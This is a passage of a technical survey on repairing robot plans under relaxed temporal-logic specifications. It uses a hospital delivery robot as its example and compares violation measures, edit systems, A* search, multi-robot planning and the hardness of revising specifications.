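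Kim and Fainekos (2014), in *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences*, let the user give each requirement a preference level. If the robot can't satisfy the specification, their program removes requirements until it can. They measure the removed set by either the sum of its preference levels or the largest level in it. In their example, a robot must keep visiting a and then b, which have levels 3 and 5. Removing b alone gives 5 by either measure, while removing both gives 8 by the sum but still 5 by the maximum.

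The maximum protects the most important goal, but once the robot has to give that goal up, keeping the others doesn't improve its score. If each of the nurse's stops has weight 12, then B, C and D all score 12, and a robot that can't reach the ward scores the same whether it makes the other stops or stays at the dock.

### Editing the robot's word

*Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) brings together several other measures. In the formulas below, r is the word that the robot's route produces and L is the set of words that satisfy the specification.

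**Minimum violation** deletes steps from r until the rest satisfies the specification. If I is the set of deleted positions and ϖ is the charge for each,

cost(r) = min ϖ|I|, over all I such that r without I is in L.

Deleting a step changes only the calculation, and the robot still drives through every place on its route. If L included the rule against entering the isolation room, a route through that room would only count as one deletion. A repair program therefore has to keep the safety rules out of L and enforce them separately. But if L contains only the nurse's request, this measure can't rank B, C and D, because deleting steps can't add a missing visit to the ward.

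"Deletion" also has a more useful sense, which is removing a task from the request instead of a step from the route. In the paper's case study, a self-driving car must visit places T1 and T4, but a closed road cuts off T1, so the car skips it for a penalty of 10. The hospital example uses deletion in this sense, with a penalty of 12 for each requested stop that the robot skips.

**Minimum revision** allows substitutions. It looks for a satisfying word s of the same length as r:

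cost(r) = min Σ c(rᵢ, sᵢ), over all s in L with |s| = |r|.

The function c gives the penalty for accepting what the robot did in place of what the specification required, and it is 0 when the two are the same. Suppose the nurse accepts the station instead of the ward for a penalty of 3 and allows no other substitution. Then A has a penalty of 0 and B has a penalty of 3. C and D get no score because the measure only compares words of the same length, so it can't represent a skipped stop.

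**Partial satisfaction** measures the work left undone, as the length of the shortest continuation t that would complete the task:

cost(r) = min |t|, over all t such that r followed by t is in L.

For the nurse's request, with one place per step, the plans score 0, 1, 1 and 2. The formula does not account for the map, on which plans B and C each need two more moves to reach the ward. It also does not account for whether the robot still has the item. Plan B leaves the item at the nurses' station, so a robot that then drove on to the ward would have nothing to deliver.

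**Deadline relaxation** applies to specifications with time windows. The program may extend the deadline of each subtask j by a delay τⱼ, and

cost = Σ τⱼ.

In the case study, the car must reach T2 and stay there for 2 time units, all within 6 time units, but the drive alone takes 7. The car finishes at time 9, so the measured departure from the request is 3. If the nurse had wanted her delivery within 4 time units, and the robot covered one unit of length per time unit, A would also be 3 time units late. No deadline extension would make B acceptable, because B never reaches the ward. The measure adds up the delays, so one delivery that is ten minutes late counts the same as ten deliveries that are each one minute late.

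**Hard and soft specifications** divide the requirements into those the robot must satisfy and those it should satisfy if possible. A plan's score, where lower is better, is its travel, plus a large constant M if it satisfies only the hard requirements. If the safety rules are hard and the request is soft, the four plans score 7, M + 5, M + 2 and M. The robot chooses A when A is available. If the ward becomes unreachable, the robot stays at the dock, because completing part of the request doesn't lower the score and the remaining plans are ranked by travel alone.

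The constant also has to be larger than any possible saving in travel if the requirement should always take priority over travel. In the case study, the car should cross a certain bridge if possible, and the penalty for not crossing it is 10. If reaching the bridge required a long enough detour, the car would skip it, which is reasonable for a mild preference.

### One problem behind the measures

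Kamale and colleagues show that these five measures, along with ordinary planning that allows no relaxation, are cases of a single problem. It has two ingredients: a relation R, which lists the permitted ways to transform a satisfying word, and a cost w for each transformation. The program then looks for a satisfying word s and a route with word r that

minimize w(s, r), subject to s ∈ L and r ∈ R(s).

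The program starts from a word s that would fulfil the request and finds the lowest-weight change permitted by R that turns it into a word r the robot can carry out. For minimum revision, R swaps symbols one for one. For partial satisfaction, R cuts off the end of s, and w counts the missing steps. For deadline relaxation, s meets the original deadlines and r meets the extended ones. For hard and soft specifications, R leaves the word unchanged, and w adds M if the word violates the soft specification.

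The proofs do not cover the weighted sum of unmet goals. Kim and Fainekos apply one penalty for each requirement they remove, however often the robot skips it, while a transformation of words usually applies a penalty for every change.

Plan repair also requires r to satisfy the safety rules exactly as written. The 2021 case study puts "avoid the obstacle" and "visit T1" in the same formula, so whoever writes R has to make sure that it does not allow hitting the obstacle in exchange for a penalty. Applying R only to the request is safer.

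### Edit systems

A user needs some way to write R down. Kamale and colleagues use a weighted finite state edit system, an automaton whose transitions each carry a pair of symbols and a penalty. One symbol is what the request contains and the other is what the robot does instead. The symbol ε stands for nothing, so replacing a stop with ε deletes it. The nurse's edit system has three rules:

- ward ↦ station, penalty 3;
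- ward ↦ ε, penalty 12;
- pharmacy ↦ ε, penalty 12.

Everything else passes through unchanged at no cost.

Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, describe a robot that has to pick up bread and ice cream at a supermarket. If it can't, the user will accept bread from the nearest bakery for a penalty of 5, ice cream from the nearest shop for 7, or no ice cream for 12. The two changes of shop are minimum revision, and dropping the ice cream is minimum violation. If the supermarket is closed, buying both items elsewhere has a total penalty of 12, while buying only the bread has a total penalty of 17. The user gave no rule for dropping the bread, so a plan without bread is forbidden. If the bakery is closed too, the program finds no solution, even though the robot could still fetch the ice cream.

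The penalties for substituting a task and for skipping it have to be chosen together. In the 2021 case study, the substitutes for T1 have penalties of 5, 8, 11 and 14, and in a separate scenario skipping T1 has a penalty of 10. If the two sets were combined, the car would never use the substitutes with penalties of 11 and 14, because skipping the task would have a lower penalty.

An edit system with several states can also replace groups of steps. One rule in the 2021 paper replaces one time unit at P1 with two at Q1. Another replaces two time units at P2 with two at S1 followed by one at S2. A system with one state can't express such rules, because it has no memory and treats each symbol separately.

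Whether a rule replaces a single symbol or a whole visit affects what the robot does. In one scenario, the car must spend two time units at T1, with T2 as the substitute, but the only part of T1 it can reach is a no-parking zone. With single-symbol rules, the route with the lowest penalty has the car spend one unit passing through T1 and the other at T2, so it completes a stay at neither. With a rule for the whole visit, the car spends both units at T2. The hospital could use the same kind of rule to replace "ward" with "station, station", so that the robot waits a step for someone to take the item.

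Rules can also depend on where a stop comes in the request. In another scenario, the rules replace an early visit to T4 with a visit to T5 and delete the last visit to T4 for a penalty of 10. *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kamale and Vasile, 2024) extends such rules to teams of robots. For example, one rule replaces a visit to A with simultaneous visits to B and D for a penalty of 2.

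### The four plans compared

The table lists the hospital plans' scores under each measure except deadline relaxation, since the nurse set no deadline. The step edits score is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the language model's plan into the new one. The row for hard and soft specifications leaves out travel, and a dash means the measure gives no finite score.

| Measure | A: ward | B: station | C: pharmacy only | D: dock |
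|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step edits from the proposed plan | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of unmet goals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest unmet goal, at 12 each | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Minimum violation, deleting the robot's steps | 0 | – | – | – |
| Minimum revision | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| Steps left to do | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard rules, soft request | 0 | M | M | M |
| Request penalties from the edit system | 0 | 3 | 12 | 24 |

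Every measure except all-or-nothing ranks A first, so the choice of measure hardly matters while A is possible. It matters when the route from the corridor to the ward is closed, because only minimum revision and the edit system then rank B above C, and only the edit system also ranks C above D.

### Plan, request and purpose

The measures differ partly because all-or-nothing and step edits compare the new plan with the language model's plan, while the others compare it with the request. RoboGuard describes staying close to the proposed plan as following the user's preferences, but the plan and the request differ when the model misunderstands the user. If the model had proposed plan B, the checker would have approved it as safe with no departure from the plan, and the nurse's item would have gone to the wrong place.

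Counting step edits also penalizes changes that the nurse doesn't care about. Replacing the isolation room with the scan corridor adds the same penalty as replacing the ward with the station. Still, the plan's steps can matter. Other robots may have scheduled their routes around them, or the steps may reflect a wish from the conversation that is missing from the formula. A small penalty for step edits, used only to break ties between plans with equal request penalties, would allow for this.

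The user's purpose is harder to measure. If the nurse needs a drug and a colleague can carry it over from the station, plan B is nearly as good as A. If the item is a patient's lunch, B may be little better than C. The request formula is the same in both cases, but the penalty of 3 fits only the first. Even a plan with no penalty can fail the user's purpose, for instance if the patient has moved to another ward.

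Kim and Fainekos try to stay close to the designer's "initial intention" by letting the program remove requirements but not add them. This prevents the program from adding errands nobody requested, but it also rules out the nurses' station, which may be the closest thing to what the nurse wanted.

### Adding travel to the penalties

Most planners also care about travel. Kamale and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, minimize

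travel + λ × relaxation cost,

where λ sets the exchange rate between the two. In the hospital, the four totals are 7, 5 + 3λ, 2 + 12λ and 24λ. With λ = 1, they are 7, 8, 14 and 24, and A wins. But if λ is below 2/3, B wins, and the robot takes the item to the station although it could have reached the ward. Below 1/3 the robot goes no farther than the pharmacy, and below 1/6 it stays at the dock.

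The 2025 paper gives unchanged tasks a penalty of zero so that the program won't relax a request the robot could fully meet. These figures show that a zero penalty isn't enough to prevent this when the total includes travel. The units matter too. In the paper's tests on New York City's road network, λ is 1 and the penalties are 3 and 5, while the totals run from about 22,700 to 94,600, so the penalties have almost no influence on the route.

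A designer can avoid the problem by comparing penalties first and using travel only to break ties. The robot will then take a detour of any length to avoid a penalty of 3. If the nurse would rather have the item at the station now than on the ward much later, the sum is the better model, provided someone has chosen λ carefully.

The same trade-off arises between changing a task and delaying it. In one scenario of the 2021 paper, a car should spend 3 time units at T1 within the first 5, which is impossible. The program minimizes λ times the task cost plus (1 − λ) times the time taken. If λ is below 0.25, the car goes to T5 instead and finishes on time. If λ is above 0.33, it goes to T1 and finishes 7 time units late. Between those values, the plan is a compromise that finishes 3 time units late. Few users could tell in advance whether a λ of 0.2 or 0.4 would better match their preferences.

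### Who sets the penalties

In all of these papers the penalties come from "the user", but in a hospital several people have a claim to set them. The nurse knows how urgent the item is, the staff at the station must carry whatever the robot leaves there, and the hospital pays for the robot's time. The hospital could set default penalties for each kind of delivery and let the nurse adjust them. Her adjustments can't make the plan less safe as long as the edit rules never change the safety rules.

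People find it easier to choose between two plans than to state a number, and a program can infer penalties from their choices. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) had users draw traffic rules, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid, on a map of a simulated factory. The program then showed each user pairs of routes, with their durations and the rules they broke. It assumed that users judge a route by its travel time plus a hidden weight for each breach, so each choice gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy.

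In the hospital example, let s be the penalty for the station and d the penalty for a skipped stop, both in units of travel. If the nurse prefers A to B, then 7 ≤ 5 + s, so s is at least 2. If she prefers B to C, then 5 + s ≤ 2 + d, so d is at least s + 3. These answers are enough to rank the four plans, though not to determine that her penalties are 3 and 12. To find an upper limit for s, the program would have to offer her a longer route to the ward and check whether she switched to the station.

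### Do people prefer the cheaper repair?

No user study seems to have tested whether people accept the repairs to which an edit system gives a low penalty. The three papers on edit systems that Kamale led use illustrative numbers for the penalties. The closest evidence comes from the factory study, in which 30 of 31 participants accepted at least one route that departed from their own rules. They chose the alternative in 44% of the comparisons, and the revised rules cut average task time by 14%. People seem willing to relax their requests once they can see the drawbacks of keeping them.

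The evidence for adding up fixed weights is more mixed. Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could explain, and others may have been inconsistent in ways the test couldn't detect. Some rejected a route because it broke a minor rule and a major one together, although they would have accepted the minor breach alone. The interface gave them no way to tell the program this. Most participants also came from one university's engineering faculty.

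In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to choose between car trajectories in seven pairs. A rule that compared safety first, then distance from the target, then path length matched 84.9% of the 146 votes. An equal-weight sum of the three matched 65.1%, largely because it produced four ties, and path length alone matched 38.0%, which is worse than guessing. This supports ranking closeness to the request above path length. But when one car reached the target and the other stopped short on a simpler path, 6 of the 21 people preferred the one that stopped short. No pair made people choose between safety and reaching the target, so the survey can't show how they would trade one for the other.

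*ScenicRules* (2026) reports that a fixed ranking of driving rules agreed with human preferences in 80.9% of comparisons. The typical annotator agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time, so no single ranking could have done much better. Choosing a separate ranking for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, though some of that gain may come from fitting the rankings to the same human choices used to test them. For a hospital robot, this suggests separate penalties for drugs, meals and linen instead of one list for everything.

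### When the user cannot rank the plans

A cost also ranks plans that the user may be unable to rank. Suppose the item is a controlled drug and the robot can't reach the ward. The nurse may not be able to say whether the robot should leave the drug at the station or wait with it at the pharmacy. A small improvement to one option, such as a shorter route, wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the nurse found the two equally good.

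Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, represent such preferences with an automaton whose states have ranks, where some ranks have no order between them. In their example, a robot pollinates a garden. The user most prefers a plan that pollinates tulips first and then another kind of flower, and least prefers one that pollinates nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids both fall in between, and the user does not rank one above the other. The nurse's preferences would have the same shape, with A at the top, D at the bottom, and B and C in between, neither ranked above the other.

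Their program learns the automaton from the user's comparisons of pairs of plans. For each pair, the user can say that one plan is better, that the two are equally good, or that they are incomparable. With enough well-chosen comparisons, the program recovers the user's preferences exactly, though finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of answers is computationally hard in general. The method also assumes that the user's answers are consistent, and the factory study gives some reason to doubt this.

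Planning with such preferences means looking for plans that no other plan beats, and there may be several. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) and *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) give methods for this when the robot's actions have uncertain results. Neither includes an interface for ordinary users to state their preferences, which both leave to future work. In the hospital, a program that found B and C unranked could show the nurse both plans and ask her to choose. If she wasn't there to answer, it would need a default that the hospital had chosen in advance.

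## Computing the safe plan closest to the request

Comparing plans A to D by hand works because there are only four. In a real building the robot could take millions of routes, and each could complete, change or skip different stops. Once someone has set the penalties, though, finding the best repair is a shortest-path problem, much like the one a car's navigation system solves. The graph is larger than the map because each node also records what the robot has done so far.

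### The procedure

The program needs the map, the safety rules, the request, the edit system and λ, the exchange rate between penalties and travel.

1. Turn the map into a graph. Each place is a node, and each possible move is an edge weighted by its length.
2. Translate the safety rules into an automaton. The hospital's has the states "not scanned", "scanned" and "trap".
3. Translate the request into a second automaton. The nurse's request needs three states: "pharmacy and ward to do", "ward to do" and "done".
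4. Write the permitted changes and their penalties as an edit system. The nurse's has a single state, because her three edit rules don't depend on earlier events.
5. Form the product graph. Each node combines a place with a state of the rule automaton, the edit system and the request automaton.
6. Delete every node that contains the trap state.
7. Find the shortest path from the starting node to any node where both automata accept. The weight of an edge is its travel plus λ times its penalty.
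8. Read off the places along the path and turn each move into a robot action.

In step 5, each move of the robot updates both automata. The rule automaton reads the label of the place the robot enters, while the request automaton reads the label that the edit system puts in its place. Arriving at the nurses' station therefore creates two edges. On one, the request automaton reads "station" and stays in its current state. On the other, it reads "ward" and moves to "done", with a penalty of 3. To skip a stop, the robot stays put while the request automaton advances as if it had read the missing label, with a penalty of 12.

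If the rule automaton read the edited labels too, a user could weaken a safety rule by accident. For example, if a user allowed the pharmacy as a substitute for the scan corridor, the robot could visit the pharmacy, count as having scanned the item, and deliver it unscanned.

### The hospital robot's search

The 6 places in the hospital, 3 rule states and 3 request states give 54 combinations. Deleting the trap state leaves 36, of which the robot can reach only 14. For example, it can't be at the station without having passed the scan corridor, or be on the ward while still needing to visit it.

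A standard way to search the graph is Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly processes the node with the lowest total so far and updates the totals of its neighbours. With λ = 1, it processes seven nodes:

| Order | Place | Rule state | Still to do | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dock | not scanned | pharmacy, ward | 0 |
| 2 | Pharmacy | not scanned | ward | 2 |
| 3 | Dock | not scanned | ward | 4 |
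| 4 | Scan corridor | scanned | ward | 4 |
| 5 | Nurses' station | scanned | ward | 5 |
| 6 | Pharmacy | scanned | ward | 6 |
| 7 | Ward | scanned | nothing | 7 |

The seventh node completes the request, so the search stops. Tracing the path back gives plan A, and the robot receives the actions goto(pharmacy), goto(scan), goto(ward).

Plan B is still in the queue with a total of 8, and plan C with 14. Plan D would have a total of 24, but the search abandons it early because its first step, skipping the pharmacy, has a penalty of 12, and the robot can reach the same node for 4 by driving to the pharmacy and back.

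### Why the program deletes the trap

If a designer keeps the trap nodes and adds a penalty M for breaking the rules, the language model's unsafe plan has a lower total than Plan A whenever M is below 3. The unsafe plan has length 4 and fulfils the request, so its total is 4 + M, and Plan A's total is 7.

A larger M helps only until circumstances change. With M = 5, the robot behaves safely on the full map. If the scan corridor closes, the best safe plan is C, with a total of 14, but the robot chooses the unsafe plan because its total is only 9. M would now have to be more than 10. If the nurse also raised the penalty for skipping a stop from 12 to 40 because her delivery was important, she would make the robot less safe, since M would then have to be more than 38.

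The problem is worse if the edit system doesn't allow the robot to skip the ward. No safe plan then exists when the corridor is closed, so the program returns the unsafe plan for every finite M. A program that deletes the trap first correctly reports that it found no plan.

### What the search guarantees

The guarantee requires a correct map and labels, formulas that express what the hospital means, and deterministic motion, so that a robot that sets off for the scan corridor arrives there. Under these assumptions, every plan the search returns obeys the safety rules, and no other safe plan that the edit system permits has a lower total weight. If the search runs out of nodes without completing the request, the edit system permits no safe plan. Dijkstra's algorithm also requires that no edge has a negative weight.

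Wrong penalties can't make the plan unsafe, but errors in the map or the formulas can, as can people moving or doors closing after the search.

In their 2025 paper on A\* search, Kamale and colleagues also assume deterministic motion in a fully known environment. Their construction guarantees that the permitted edits connect the robot's word to one that satisfies the specification. Their correctness lemma makes the stronger claim that the robot's word itself satisfies the specification after any relaxation, which, read literally, can't hold for a robot that has skipped a stop. The weaker guarantee is all the user asked for in a request, but it would be too weak for a safety rule, which is another reason to apply the edits only to the request.

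Some programs repair a plan by changing only part of it. *LOGIV* (2026) keeps the unfinished actions that a failure doesn't affect and works backwards through them to find what they require. It then plans a new fragment to meet those requirements, validates the fragment together with the kept actions, and may replace a larger part of the plan if validation fails. In the hospital, this could keep the pharmacy and the ward and replace the isolation room with the scan corridor, which gives plan A. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that a repair will be minimal, or that it will find a repair whenever one exists.

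*Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* uses a "minimal-edit projection", in which a supervisor proposes corrected plans until no violations remain or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. This loop doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit either.

### The three-way product

The procedure adapts Kamale and colleagues' 2021 method, which combines the map, the edit system and one specification automaton into a three-way product, then finds the plan with a standard shortest-path algorithm.

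Their product has no separate automaton for safety rules, but the hospital can use it unchanged by applying those rules first. The graph of seven safe nodes described earlier can serve as the map in the three-way product, so every route the program considers is already safe.

Building the product takes time at most proportional to the number of edges in the map multiplied by the numbers of edges in the edit system and the specification automaton. Searching a product with V nodes and E edges takes time of order E + V log V. An edit system with one state and one loop does not increase the bound on building time, so for simple measures such as minimum violation, the general method is asymptotically as fast as the specialized methods it replaces.

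The program builds only nodes that the robot can reach and from which it can still finish. Kamale and colleagues compared the resulting graph with the full set of combinations:

| Places in the map | Size of the edit system | All combinations | Nodes built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 8 | 1,872 | 352 |
| 300 | 8 | 4,784 | 898 |
| 22 | 14 | 616 | 106 |
| 22 | 453 | 19,932 | 986 |

In the first two tests, the product and the time needed to build it grew in proportion to the map. In the other two, the edit system became 32 times larger, but the product became only about 9 times larger. Most combinations of a place and an edit state never occur, so a long list of permitted substitutions can be practical. However, the largest map has only 300 places, while a hospital floor divided into one-metre squares would have thousands.

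When two objectives compete, such as keeping a task unchanged and finishing it on time, a parametric version of Dijkstra's algorithm returns the best plan for every value of λ, so the program doesn't have to fix λ in advance. The number of different plans is finite because a best plan never needs to visit the same node of the product twice. A designer can therefore compare these plans and choose one.

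### Searching a city with A\*

Dijkstra's algorithm explores in every direction, including away from the goal. A\* reduces this by first processing the node with the lowest g + h, where g is the total so far and h is an estimate of what remains. In ordinary route planning, h is often the straight-line distance to the destination. A temporal logic task has no single destination, since the robot may have to make several stops in any order, with several possible places for each.

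In the 2025 paper, Kamale and colleagues measure progress in the task. They combine the request automaton with the edit system into a "relaxed specification automaton" and use

h = γ × d,

where d is the shortest distance in this automaton from the current state to a final one, and γ is a scaling factor that the designer chooses. The program can calculate every d in a few milliseconds before the search starts. It also never builds the product, and generates each node only when the search gets there.

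They tested the method on New York City's road network, which has 378,040 nodes. The first task was to visit three places in order. The second offered a choice between two groups of errands, and the third was a long list of errands, some in a fixed order. The table gives the search times, with the increase in total cost over the optimum in brackets.

| Task | No heuristic | A\*, lower γ | A\*, higher γ |
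|---|---|---|---|
| Three stops | 8.3 s | 3.8 s (0%) | – |
| Three stops, edits allowed | 147 s | 114 s (0%) | – |
| Choice of errands | 28 s | 10.8 s (0%) | 6.6 s (16%) |
| Choice of errands, edits allowed | 234 s | 68 s (0.1%) | 45 s (32%) |
| Long list | 237 s | 53 s (under 0.1%) | 17 s (3%) |
| Long list, edits allowed | 2,957 s | 521 s (21%) | 270 s (21%) |

A\* was faster every time, reducing search time by anywhere from about a fifth to more than nine tenths. On small 20-by-20 grids, the reduction was between 92% and 94%. The loss of optimality varied just as much. On one grid, the program chose a substitute with a higher penalty than necessary, and the total was 16 above the optimum.

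This happens in the hospital example if γ is 11 and d counts the transitions left in the request automaton. Then d is 2 at the start, 1 after the pharmacy and 0 when the request is done. Once the robot has reached the pharmacy, the scan corridor has a score of 4 + 11 = 15 and skipping the ward has a score of 14 + 0 = 14, so the program returns plan C. Its total is twice that of plan A, and the nurse gets no delivery although the robot could have reached the ward. With γ below 10, the program finds plan A.

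Kamale and colleagues report an approximate upper bound of 1.5 times the optimal cost. They found it by varying γ for a single task on a 100 by 100 grid, and they describe no permitted edits for that task. The hospital example exceeds this bound, so the bound is not a guarantee.

A\* is certain to find an optimal plan if h never overestimates the remaining cost. The program never returns to a node it has processed, so h must also never drop by more than the cost of the robot's step. This is guaranteed only if γ is no larger than the cost of the lowest-cost edge that advances the request automaton. In the hospital, that edge is the drive from the dock to the pharmacy, so γ can be at most 2. In a city, it might be the last few metres of road before a bakery, and a γ that small would hardly speed up the search. This is presumably why the values in the New York tests run from 500 to 27,000.

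The team chose γ by solving the same problem repeatedly with different values. Checking whether a value still gives the optimal plan requires knowing the optimum, which takes the slow search that A\* is meant to avoid. A hospital could run that search overnight for a set of typical requests. The plans would be safe with any γ as long as the program had deleted the trap, but they might not be the closest ones to the request.

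A more informative heuristic can slow the search. The team tried one that also measured the map distance to the next useful place. The search processed fewer nodes but took longer overall, because each estimate required so much calculation.

### Teams of robots

With several robots, the program has to consider every combination of their positions. Two robots in the hospital have 36 combinations and ten have about 60 million, not counting automaton states.

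Kamale and Vasile avoid this by assuming that the robots are identical, so only the number of robots making each move matters. For each move on the map and each transition of the relaxed specification automaton, an integer variable counts the robots that make that move during that transition. They use these variables in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with a commercial solver.

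The constraints require that as many robots leave each place as entered it, and that the whole team take each automaton transition together. If a transition requires a robot at A, at least one robot must be there. The solver then minimizes travel plus λ times the penalties.

In the team's main example, 30 robots collect samples, monitor regions and upload data on a map of 20 places. When the time limit for one sampling task became too short, the program used a permitted substitute. When a whole zone became unavailable, it used two substitutes and left the surplus robots standing still. Computing time rose at first as robots were added, then changed little up to 400 robots. It grew exponentially with the number of atomic propositions, because each transition depends on a set of propositions, and n propositions can form 2ⁿ sets.

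The flexibility makes the method slow on easy problems. With three robots, a simpler program without edits solved four feasible tasks in at most 0.02 seconds, while the new one took 0.8 to 14 seconds. On two tasks that were impossible as written, the simpler program could only report failure, while the new one found a relaxed plan in about 30 seconds.

The method doesn't support skipping a stop, so it couldn't choose plan C or D. Its specifications also can't use "not", so Kamale and Vasile suggest removing forbidden places from the map instead. That works for the isolation room but not for the drop-off rule, because the ward is forbidden only until the robot has scanned its item. Using the graph of seven safe nodes as the map would solve this, because each robot's position in the graph would also show whether that robot had passed the scan corridor.

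A designer should also check the units of the penalties. The objective multiplies each penalty by the number of robots that go through the transition, which is always the whole team. With 30 robots, a penalty of 5 therefore counts as 150. Adding idle robots makes the program less likely to change the request, unless the designer divides λ by the size of the team.

### Changing the specification instead of the plan

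The methods so far add a penalty each time the robot departs from the request. Another approach finds the smallest change to the specification that would make it achievable, and the robot then follows the new specification exactly. Finding this change is much harder. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

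In this version, each transition of the specification automaton has conditions, such as "the robot is in a and not in b". The program may only remove conditions, and the distance between the old and new automata is the number of conditions it removes.

The problem is difficult because a single transition of the automaton appears many times in the product graph, paired with different places on the map, so removing one of its conditions can open many edges at once. Each removed condition therefore counts only once along a path, however many times the path relies on its removal. For example, a path that needs to remove a, then b, then a again counts as two removals.

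Dijkstra's algorithm can't guarantee finding the smallest set of conditions to remove, because it stores only one best way to reach each node. In an example from the paper, the algorithm can reach a node by removing either conditions 1 and 2 or conditions 1 and 3. Both sets have size 2, and the algorithm keeps the first. The rest of the path requires removing 3 and 4, so the total is four conditions, whereas keeping the second set would have given three. To guarantee the best answer, the algorithm would have to store many sets at each node.

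The proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a path problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃". The graph starts with a fork for each variable, with one branch for true and one for false. Both branches have a gap, and filling either one adds 1 to the path's weight. The graph then has a section for each clause, with three parallel branches, one for each alternative, which also have gaps. Filling the "true" gap for x₁ also fills the gap on every clause branch that x₁ would satisfy, without adding weight. A path from start to finish with weight n therefore exists exactly when the clauses can all be true. Without the shared gaps, Dijkstra's algorithm would solve the problem easily.

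Kim and colleagues also give a fast approximation algorithm, which adapts Dijkstra's algorithm to keep the smallest set of removed conditions found so far for each node. It always finds a valid revision if one exists, but not always the smallest. Suppose a path requires one initial removal and then has 29 stages, each of which can be passed by removing either one condition specific to that stage or two conditions that work at every stage. The algorithm removes the single condition each time, for a total of 30 removals, although the minimum is 3. The ratio grows without bound as paths get longer. Kim and colleagues proved that the algorithm removes at most twice the minimum number of conditions for one class of graphs, those with no cycles or crossing edges in which all paths merge at the same node.

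On random graphs, the approximation was never more than a third worse than the optimum. With 529 nodes, it took 1.9 seconds on average, while an exhaustive search averaged 36 minutes and finished only 137 of 200 cases within the eight-hour limit. The comparison includes only the cases that the exhaustive search finished, which were probably the easier ones. The largest solution the exhaustive search found at that size had 5 conditions, while the approximation returned solutions with up to 30 on the full set. It is unknown how close to optimal those larger solutions were. The prototype's practical limit was about 60,000 nodes, where it finished two of ten cases in nearly two hours each.

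When the conditions have preference levels, the measure determines how hard the problem is. Kim and Fainekos showed that minimizing the sum of the removed levels is still NP-complete, while Dijkstra's algorithm can minimize the largest removed level exactly. It remains exact when conditions are shared, because using a condition twice doesn't change the maximum. However, it removes more conditions, averaging 3.2 on random graphs with 100 nodes, compared with 1.95 when approximately minimizing the sum.

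A penalty for each change is the natural choice for the nurse's single delivery, but less clearly so for a round of ten. If the robot leaves all ten items at the station, the nurse may feel that she has made one concession, not ten. An edit system can represent this by tracking which concessions she has already made, and the shortest path is still exact. However, the problem remains hard because the graph needs a state for every combination of concessions, which means 1,024 states for ten possible concessions.

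### What makes the graph too large

The number of nodes is at most the number of places times the number of states in each automaton, so moderate increases in several of these numbers can make the search impractical. In the largest New York task, the request automaton had 48 states, the edit system had 3, and there were 378,040 places. This gave more than 54 million combinations, of which the search without a heuristic processed 20 million.

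Allowing stops in any order is a common reason an automaton needs many states. It has to track which stops the robot has made, so n stops need 2ⁿ states, compared with n + 1 in a fixed order. For five stops, that is 32 states instead of 6. Safety rules also differ in how many states they add. "Never enter the isolation room" adds none once the trap state is removed, because it only rules out places the robot can go. A rule such as "no drop-off before the scan" can double the number of states, and ten unrelated rules of this kind can multiply it by 1,024.

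Deadlines enlarge the map as well as the automaton, because the 2021 method handles them by dividing every route into steps of one time unit. If the hospital robot covers one unit of length per time unit, the map grows from 6 nodes to 14, counting each direction of travel separately. With steps a tenth as long, it would have 194 nodes.

An engineer can find the cause by recording the size of each automaton before the program forms the product, and again after adding each rule. A jump in size points to the rule responsible, and rewriting that rule or setting the order of some stops in advance may be enough. If the automata are small but the program runs out of memory, generating nodes only as the search needs them should help. If the search processes most of the nodes it could reach, a heuristic is worth trying.

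When the program finds no plan, it should report whether it processed every reachable node or ran out of time or memory, because in the second case a safe route to the ward may still exist.

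## When rules conflict or no safe plan fits the request

There may be no permitted plan because the request is too demanding, the rules contradict each other, or an event has made otherwise compatible rules conflict. Each cause calls for a different response, so proving that no permitted plan exists isn't enough to determine what to change.

### Three causes of failure

Suppose the route from the scan corridor to the ward is closed. The robot can still obey both safety rules, so only the request has to change, and the edit system offers the nurses' station instead. If the user hasn't permitted any change that would help, the robot should wait somewhere safe and ask.

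Suppose someone adds a rule that the robot must visit the isolation room at the end of each shift for disinfection. This rule, F isolation, contradicts G ¬isolation, which forbids the robot from ever entering that room, whatever the building's layout. The robot shouldn't choose between them every evening, because the mistake is in the rules. The system should refuse to start and send both rules to the people who wrote them.

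Rules that are normally compatible can conflict in an emergency. For example, a rule might require the robot to leave the pharmacy within one time unit of a fire alarm sounding and stay out until the alarm ends. Suppose the alarm sounds while the robot is in the pharmacy with an unscanned item, and fire doors have closed the routes to the dock and the scan corridor. The only way out leads to the isolation room. Staying would break the alarm rule and leaving would break the isolation rule, so the robot has to break one, preferably the less important.

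A program can tell these cases apart with two checks. It first searches for a safe plan from the robot's current position, applying all the rules but ignoring the request. If it finds one, the request must shrink. If it doesn't, it checks whether any word satisfies the rules. If no word does, the rules contradict each other. Otherwise, the problem lies in the present situation. With only the two original rules, if the robot has broken neither so far, the request is always the part that must shrink, because the robot can keep both rules by standing still.

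### Choosing which formulas to give up

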